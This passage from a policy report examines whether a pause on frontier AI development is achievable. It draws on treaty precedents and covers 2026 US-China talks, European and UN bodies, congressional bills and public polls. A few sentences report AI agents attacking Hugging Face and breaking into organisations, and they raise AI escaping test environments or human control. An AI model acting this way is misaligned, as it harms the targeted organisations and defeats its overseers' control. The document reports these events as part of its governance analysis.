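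This precedent gives reason to doubt that whistleblowers would expose a secret AI project. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, far more than the 1,254 contributors Google listed for its Gemini models, yet it stayed largely secret for about 15 years. But the convention provided no inspectors for Soviet scientists to talk to, and Davis argues that Western governments had stopped looking because they cared mainly about nuclear weapons.

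Soviet leaders also doubted that the United States had given up its programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* suggests that an American deception campaign may have strengthened these doubts. Inspections might therefore have reassured the Soviet Union as well as making cheating harder.

The convention partly succeeded. The American programme stayed closed, and *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) says there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological weapon in the convention's first 50 years. Fear of nuclear retaliation and the difficulty of controlling germs may partly explain the lack of attacks.

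### Missiles and inspectors

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. They agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles and monitored the gates of a missile factory.

The 1991 START treaty used similar methods for long-range weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how inspectors watched certain sites around the clock and searched any vehicle large enough to carry a restricted item. They could also visit suspicious places at short notice. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring, which relied mainly on satellites.

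Missiles suited this kind of inspection because they are large and come from only a few factories. Advanced AI chips also come from only a few factories, but inspectors can learn most of what they need to know about missiles by counting them, while for chips they also have to find out how they are being used.

Political disputes later ended the INF Treaty and the inspections of long-range weapons. The INF Treaty's inspections stopped on schedule in 2001, but the treaty remained in force until 2019, when the United States left after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile and complaining that the treaty did not bind China. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in 2026. A US–China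 pause could be just as vulnerable to a crisis over Taiwan, even if its inspections worked well.

### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol.

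The first version of the Montreal Protocol would only have halved CFC production by the end of the century. In 1990 governments decided to end production altogether, with more time for poorer countries. Every UN member has since joined the treaty, and countries have stopped nearly all CFC production.

The protocol's Article 4 pressured countries to join by requiring members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect, and later to stop exporting to them. Richer members also paid for poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. The MIRI draft combines similar pressure and rewards, with chips in place of CFCs.

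CFC manufacturers could sell substitutes instead. DuPont, the largest producer, was already developing them when it announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. During a pause, companies that train frontier models could sell more access to their existing models, but those sales would not replace the profits investors expect from better ones.

Governments mostly report their own figures under the Montreal Protocol, but scientists can check them by measuring the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply. Scientists could not detect a secret AI training run this way, because it would leave no such trace in the air.

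The Montreal Protocol also lets its members tighten it quickly. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the decision binds all members. A similar rule could quickly lower a compute ceiling, but the United States and China would probably not let other countries outvote them.

### How AI compares

The table compares the features that made restraint easier or harder in each case.

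| Technology | Who had to hold back | Could others see it? | Commercial value | Substitutes | Had it already caused harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Three countries at first | Yes in the atmosphere, less reliably underground | Almost none | Underground tests | Yes, through fallout |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists in many countries | Not from outside a laboratory | Small at first, then large | Safer experiments | No |
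| Biological weapons | Every country | No, civilian laboratories could hide them | Almost none | Other weapons | Yes, Japan used them in China in the Second World War |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Two countries | Yes, with satellites and inspectors | Almost none | Missiles on submarines and aircraft | Not these missiles, but nuclear bombs had destroyed two cities |
| CFCs | A few dozen producers and users everywhere | Yes, in air samples | Billions of dollars | Other chemicals | Yes, to the ozone layer |
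| Frontier AI | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Large data centres yes, small sites and research no | Very large | Existing models and specialised AI | Yes, but not on a large scale |

The biggest advantage in pausing AI is that few companies and countries are at the frontier, and the biggest obstacle is AI's commercial value. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) contrasts a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. This exaggerates the difference because it compares the size of a market with the value of a company. Nvidia's sales were about $130 billion in the year to January 2025, which is 13 times the CFC figure, without adjusting for inflation.

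### Can countries give up something dangerous or valuable?

Countries have held back dangerous technologies before, but danger alone was not enough to make them do so. Smallpox and plague could have killed millions of people, yet the Soviet Union prepared both as weapons while the Biological Weapons Convention was in force. The nuclear test ban and the INF Treaty worked better because cheating was easier to detect and both sides kept other nuclear options.

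CFCs are a counterexample to sceptics' claim that nobody gives up a valuable technology, although CFC makers had substitutes. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a stronger counterexample. The United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their defences against each other's missiles, and Finke notes that each gave up a possible military advantage. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. But both governments had reason to doubt that such defences would work, whereas AI companies already have products that sell.

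Competition is the sceptics' best argument. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that rival scientists may be able to restrain themselves but rival companies rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. That is a reason not to rely on voluntary promises, but a treaty can bind competitors too, as the Montreal Protocol did with DuPont and its rivals.

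None of the five cases required countries to give up something as profitable as AI for years without a good substitute. An AI pause might require this, depending on how much of AI's value people could still get from existing models.

### The technologies nobody remembers

Famous cases are a biased sample, because people remember the weapons that countries built and forget many that they didn't. Countries started or considered more than 30 nuclear weapons programmes, and most ended without a bomb. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but the United States never built it.

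In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that not building a dangerous technology deserves serious consideration. According to Matuschak's notes on the piece, Grace's examples of valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety include nuclear energy, medical research and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). Most of these limits came from national laws, public opposition or professional rules rather than treaties.

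Counting forgotten cases makes restraint look more common, but not all of them are useful precedents. Governments drop many projects because they cost too much or do not work. Cancelling a weapon that the military did not want is weak evidence of whether a company would abandon a profitable AI model.

The record can also overstate restraint, because successful cheating stays secret. If Pasechnik and later defectors had not revealed the Soviet weapons program, the Biological Weapons Convention might look like a success.

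### What AI researchers take from these cases

Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement will need strong verification. They note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, unlike the nuclear and chemical agreements, and that the United States rejected a proposal to verify compliance partly because inspections might expose companies' confidential information. AI companies would probably raise the same objection.

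Inspections do not guarantee that a treaty will succeed. New START collapsed despite detailed inspections, and the Montreal Protocol succeeded with few. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that compares AI with nuclear weapons, notes that critics often cite the IAEA's difficulties with enforcement.

The treaties give less guidance on how a pause should end. Finke found that none of the treaties he studied defines when its purpose has been achieved, although several let a country leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its vital interests. He recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to build. The MIRI draft would require 12 months' notice.

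Scher uses the precedents mainly to answer people who think an AI treaty is absurd. He does not claim that a treaty would be easy, and he acknowledges that private companies build AI and that the same improvements make it both more useful and more dangerous.

As a precedent for a ban on AI research, he cites the US Atomic Energy Act, under which some ideas about nuclear weapons are secret from the moment someone has them. He admits that this is extreme and controversial. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the judge's order failed to keep the secret, and no higher court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

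Scher also suggests that an AI agreement could in one way be easier than nuclear arms control. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, but a superintelligence that nobody could control would endanger its owner too. This would be a strong reason for restraint if governments believed it, but they have less evidence than the governments that banned CFCs had. Scientists had measured the damage to the ozone layer, whereas no AI has yet escaped human control on a scale that threatens a country.

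## Do the United States, China and others want an agreement?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither has publicly promised to limit the training of more capable models. President Trump opposes almost anything that might slow American companies down. Xi Jinping talks more about safety, but nothing he has called for would require a country to stop training more capable models.

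### What the US government wants

Trump rejected a slowdown within two weeks of Amodei's 12 September essay. Before Xi visited Washington later that month, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He said China held the same position. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told other leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

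He sounded more flexible after meeting Xi later that day. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not regulations that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also told NBC that at least minimal guardrails were a good thing. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

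A pause would probably fail Trump's test. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion in May, according to Fudan University, and they were paying largely for models that did not exist yet. Rules on testing or incident reporting would cost much less, and Trump said nothing in November that rules them out.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, leads the AI talks with China and has been more consistent. "We must stay ahead," he told CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting. He thinks the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep working at the frontier. He also said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from foreign models, mostly Chinese ones. That is wrong, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations. His better argument is that criminals can download Chinese open-weight models and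 remove their safeguards, but a joint pause would also stop those models from improving.

Bessent wants the United States to stay ahead, which rules out a pause that binds only American companies. A pause in which each country's developers stop where they are may be compatible with that aim, though China would probably object to staying behind.

At home, the administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. Fudan University notes that in an executive order of 2 June, the administration recognised the security risks of frontier models but favoured partnerships with companies over compulsory clearance before release. The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September, took the same approach. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has accused Anthropic of seeking government intervention to protect its own position.

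### What the Chinese government wants

Xi usually says that AI must always remain under human control, as he did in Washington in September and again in Shenzhen. Last summer he also called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", according to Daily Sabah. These measures are meant to detect and contain dangerous systems but, unlike a pause, do not require anyone to stop building more capable ones.

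The formula also predates the current talks. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to stay under human control, for every country to have an equal right to develop it, and for no country to obstruct another's progress. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely home. A year later, Xi warned against "new historical injustices" in a speech at Shanghai's World AI Conference, as Ma (2026) reported in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*.

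China therefore wants international safety rules to come with wider access to AI. It wants the United States to stop restricting its supply of chips, and it wants poorer countries to share in AI's benefits. An American negotiator could offer chips in return for restraint, but the present US government sees chip controls as the main way to keep its lead.

Some Chinese experts distrust the American companies that call for restraint. Fudan University published an analysis in June of Anthropic's proposal for a coordinated slowdown. It points out that Anthropic made the proposal three days after filing confidentially to sell shares, and released two new models five days after that. The analysis also raises practical objections:

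- Algorithmic advances are hard for outsiders to detect.
- Models would go through several generations while governments negotiated.
- Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers work on AI, so no agreement could cover them all.
- The US military is putting AI from eight technology companies onto its classified networks, where foreign inspectors could not follow.

The last objection is strong and also applies to Chinese military networks. The third is weaker, because hardly any of those thousands of developers can afford a frontier training run, though many could exceed a ceiling as low as MIRI's. Fudan is a university and does not speak for the government, but Beijing has its own obvious reason to be wary of Amodei, who wants tighter limits on China's chips before asking it to slow down.

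### The September agreement

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led a first AI dialogue in the United States in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Trump and Xi then met in Washington on 24 and 25 September. The summit produced two commitments on AI, which appear in both governments' written statements, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

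The American and Chinese texts are nearly identical, apart from the name of the technology. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". The difference is trivial, but it shows that when the United States announces what both leaders agreed, China may not put the same thing in writing.

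The incident channel was still little more than an intention. The White House gave no starting date, and the two sides had not settled which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Without agreed criteria, an American official could reasonably have decided not to report the attack on Hugging Face, because it did not involve China. A rule that covered any escape from a test environment would have required the official to call Beijing.

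A direct line of communication between the American and Chinese governments would be useful even without a pause. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, a quick explanation might stop China from treating it as a deliberate attack. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before such a crisis.

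### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He still described the incident channel as something the governments had agreed to establish. ifeng's report on the same event, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), said the United States hoped to build the channel through the Shenzhen talks.

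Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

The official Chinese account does not mention it. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 杨 and 王 (2026) include one sentence on AI from Xi's remarks, in which he says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks, and keep AI under human control at all times. They quote Trump as wanting more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The only joint decision they report is to draw up an action plan for stable relations, with no details about AI.

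VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that the military understanding was not in any written statement released after the talks. The leaders may still have reached it in conversation, since Xi's phrase about human control could easily cover weapons. But China has not publicly committed to Bessent's version. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that the US government has not explained how much human involvement is enough. A commander might approve a whole operation and leave individual strikes to software.

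In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. Bessent's version covers far more military action but is much less certain.

The table separates what the governments have put in writing from what officials have said.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In both governments' written statements? |
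|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | An "AI Dialogue" | Yes |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | Yes, without a starting date |
| Nuclear weapons | Humans decide on their use | Humans decide on their use | Yes, since 2024 |
| Other major military action | Humans must be involved | AI in general must stay under human control | No |
| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of methods | Absent from Xinhua's report on Shenzhen | No |
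| Shared safety rules | Trump wants "moderate" ones | The countries should coordinate on risks | No |
| Limits on training | Trump opposes rules that would "stifle" AI | Absent from Xinhua's report on Shenzhen | No |

UDN reported that the next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would fit Bessent's interest in testing and bring the talks closer to regulating companies. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

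### How far the talks are from a pause

To agree on a pause, the United States and China would have to define which training is banned, tell each other where their chips are, admit inspectors, and decide how to respond to violations. They have not publicly begun any of this. Even a binding agreement that both militaries will keep humans in command would not stop AI companies from training stronger models.

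The officials in charge are also a clue to the talks' purpose. Bessent and He are economic policymakers, and UDN says that the preparations run through the two countries' trade negotiations. This lets the same people offer concessions on chips, tariffs or minerals in return for safety commitments, but it also means that any trade dispute could disrupt the AI talks.

Such a dispute was under way when the leaders met. The US Commerce Department had announced its new limits on renting chips abroad just days earlier. China's foreign ministry called them a typical case of economic coercion, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示* (2026). China could respond by using its near-monopoly on rare earths, which electronics manufacturers need. Despite a trade deal, its rare-earth exports to the United States were still about 75% below their level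 before China restricted them.

Optimists can reply that binding treaties often start with vague talks, as Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy organisation AI Safety Connect, argues in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*. In 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer, which set no limits on any chemical and mainly gave them a place to compare data. Weeks later, scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole, and in 1987 governments signed the binding Montreal Protocol. Miailhe thinks the US–China talks could similarly grow to include loss of control and recursive self-improvement.

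The comparison suggests that a forum is worth having before the evidence arrives. It also suggests that governments may need a lot of evidence. The Hugging Face attack alarmed many people in the industry, but two months later Trump still wanted to leave AI where it was.

### Europe, Britain and the chip-making countries

The EU regulates advanced AI more strictly than the United States but has not made a pause its policy. Its AI Act lets companies train models of any size, provided they manage the risks and meet the act's other requirements. In July 2026 the EU postponed the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, partly to ease the burden on business. The act's rules for the most capable general models remain in force, and a pause could build on these.

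Britain has moved away from its earlier ambitions. In 2023 it hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that China signed. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. But the government's AI update of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one.

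Britain's main contribution is technical. Miailhe says that Britain now manages a network of AI safety institutes, which also includes Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. These institutes could supply trained inspectors, whom the United States and China might accept more readily than each other's officials, but they could not make up for the two countries' absence from an agreement.

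Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines could put more pressure on developers. The Netherlands already stops ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, and Taiwan added China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list in 2025. Japan and South Korea joined the American-led San Francisco Declaration in November. All these measures protect technology from rivals rather than slowing AI everywhere. They show that the governments can restrict supply and that their policies closely follow Washington's. Using the same power against American developers would mean confronting the country that Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on for their defence.

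Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, went further at APEC, calling the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" and saying it was "past time" to develop international frameworks. According to Daily Sabah's account, he did not propose a halt to training. Miailhe wants middle powers such as Canada to pool their researchers and computers to gain a bigger say. By his figures, the EU has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity.

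### The United Nations

The UN has two new bodies for AI, and neither can order a pause. The General Assembly created both in August 2025:

- **The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** has 40 experts, who assess the evidence and publish a yearly report without telling governments what to do.
- **The Global Dialogue on AI Governance** brings governments and others together to discuss the subject, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

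Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel could still help with a pause, because either government would find it harder to dismiss a scientific assessment signed by both Chinese and American experts. But in February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members, while 117 voted in favour.

The UN Security Council can impose legal obligations on every country. In 2004 it required all states to pass laws against terrorists acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could in principle also require laws against forbidden AI training, which would save years of persuading countries to sign a treaty one by one. But the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain each have a veto. The council could therefore extend a pause to other countries once these five powers had accepted it, but could not impose one on them.

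Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the council on the risks of AI on 23 September 2026, the Associated Press reported, but the briefing did not oblige anyone to act. Miailhe did not expect that month's General Assembly to produce a binding agreement and thought it would be more useful for settling on a shared vocabulary.

### Would Congress support a halt?

The Sanders–Casar bill in Congress would halt advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Part of the Democratic Party has rallied around it. In late November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, wrote on social media that Congress's "top priority" must be to rein in frontier laboratories, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA.

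Other bills would restrict AI without stopping its development. The bipartisan Hawley–Blumenthal bill of September 2025 would require companies to put advanced models through a federal testing programme before deploying them, with fines of at least $1 million a day. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills on human responsibility in military AI, neither of which has passed, according to Frudd. The FRONTIER Act is milder than these bills.

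These bills have little time left. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. CNN reports that Democrats will then control both houses, which should make hearings and votes easier to get. But Trump could veto a pause. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted, so many Republicans would have to agree.

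Democratic control would not necessarily make a deal with China easier. Many Democrats also want tighter controls on technology exports, while China would want the United States to relax those controls. Congress might therefore become more willing to restrain American companies but less willing to offer China anything in return for restraining its own companies.

### What does the public want?

Polls in the United States and Britain have found that majorities favour caution. Gallup surveyed Americans in 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank. The Future of Life Institute polled Americans later that year, and YouGov polled Britons for the campaign group ControlAI. In 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation, asked American voters about China. The table paraphrases the questions.

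| Poll | Sample | Choice or proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules for AI safety even if development slows, or develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Do not develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or do not develop it at all | 64% chose one of these |
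| YouGov, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | US voters | Use America's lead to impose safety restrictions on all countries, or race to build powerful AI before China | 50% for restrictions, 23% for racing |

Support for restraint was lower in the poll that mentioned China, although respondents still preferred it to racing by two to one. It is unclear how much of the difference came from mentioning China, because the polls also took place on different dates and asked about different policies. To find out, pollsters could randomly split one sample and ask both halves the same question, mentioning China to only one.

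In the same Gallup survey, 79% of Americans said it was important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. Most people therefore want both safety rules and a lead, which suggests that a poll can sway their answers by mentioning only one. An agreement that also bound China would fit these preferences better than a pause by the United States alone, provided people believed that China would keep it.

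But public trust in the United States and China to regulate AI is low. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various powers to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. This is an argument for giving other countries a role in the inspections, since much of the world would doubt a deal that only the United States and China policed.

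People in China appear to be more enthusiastic about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the population, and people may be careful about what they tell pollsters. People can also like today's products and still want limits on superintelligence. But the survey gives no sign of popular pressure on Beijing to stop AI development.

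All these polls predate the attack on Hugging Face and the company leaders' calls for restraint in 2026, so concern may have grown since. None of the pollsters told respondents that a pause might mean fewer jobs, slower medical progress or less valuable savings. Support could shrink once opponents advertised those drawbacks.

### Who would have to change their mind by 2030?

Some observers have already ruled out an agreement. Rob Enderle, a technology analyst quoted by Fudan University, calls a global pause practically impossible because of the money and national security at stake. He gives no probability, and he is judging today's incentives, though the people facing them will change.

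The Chinese Communist Party will hold its next congress in 2027, at which Xi could extend his rule or begin to hand over power. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. If he keeps opposing limits on training until then, a successor who wanted a pause would have just over 11 months to start one before 2030. An agreement before 2030 would therefore probably require either Trump to change his mind or a good deal of preparation before his successor took office. Officials could do some of that preparation without mentioning a pause, by agreeing on how to test models, what counts as an incident and how to count chips.
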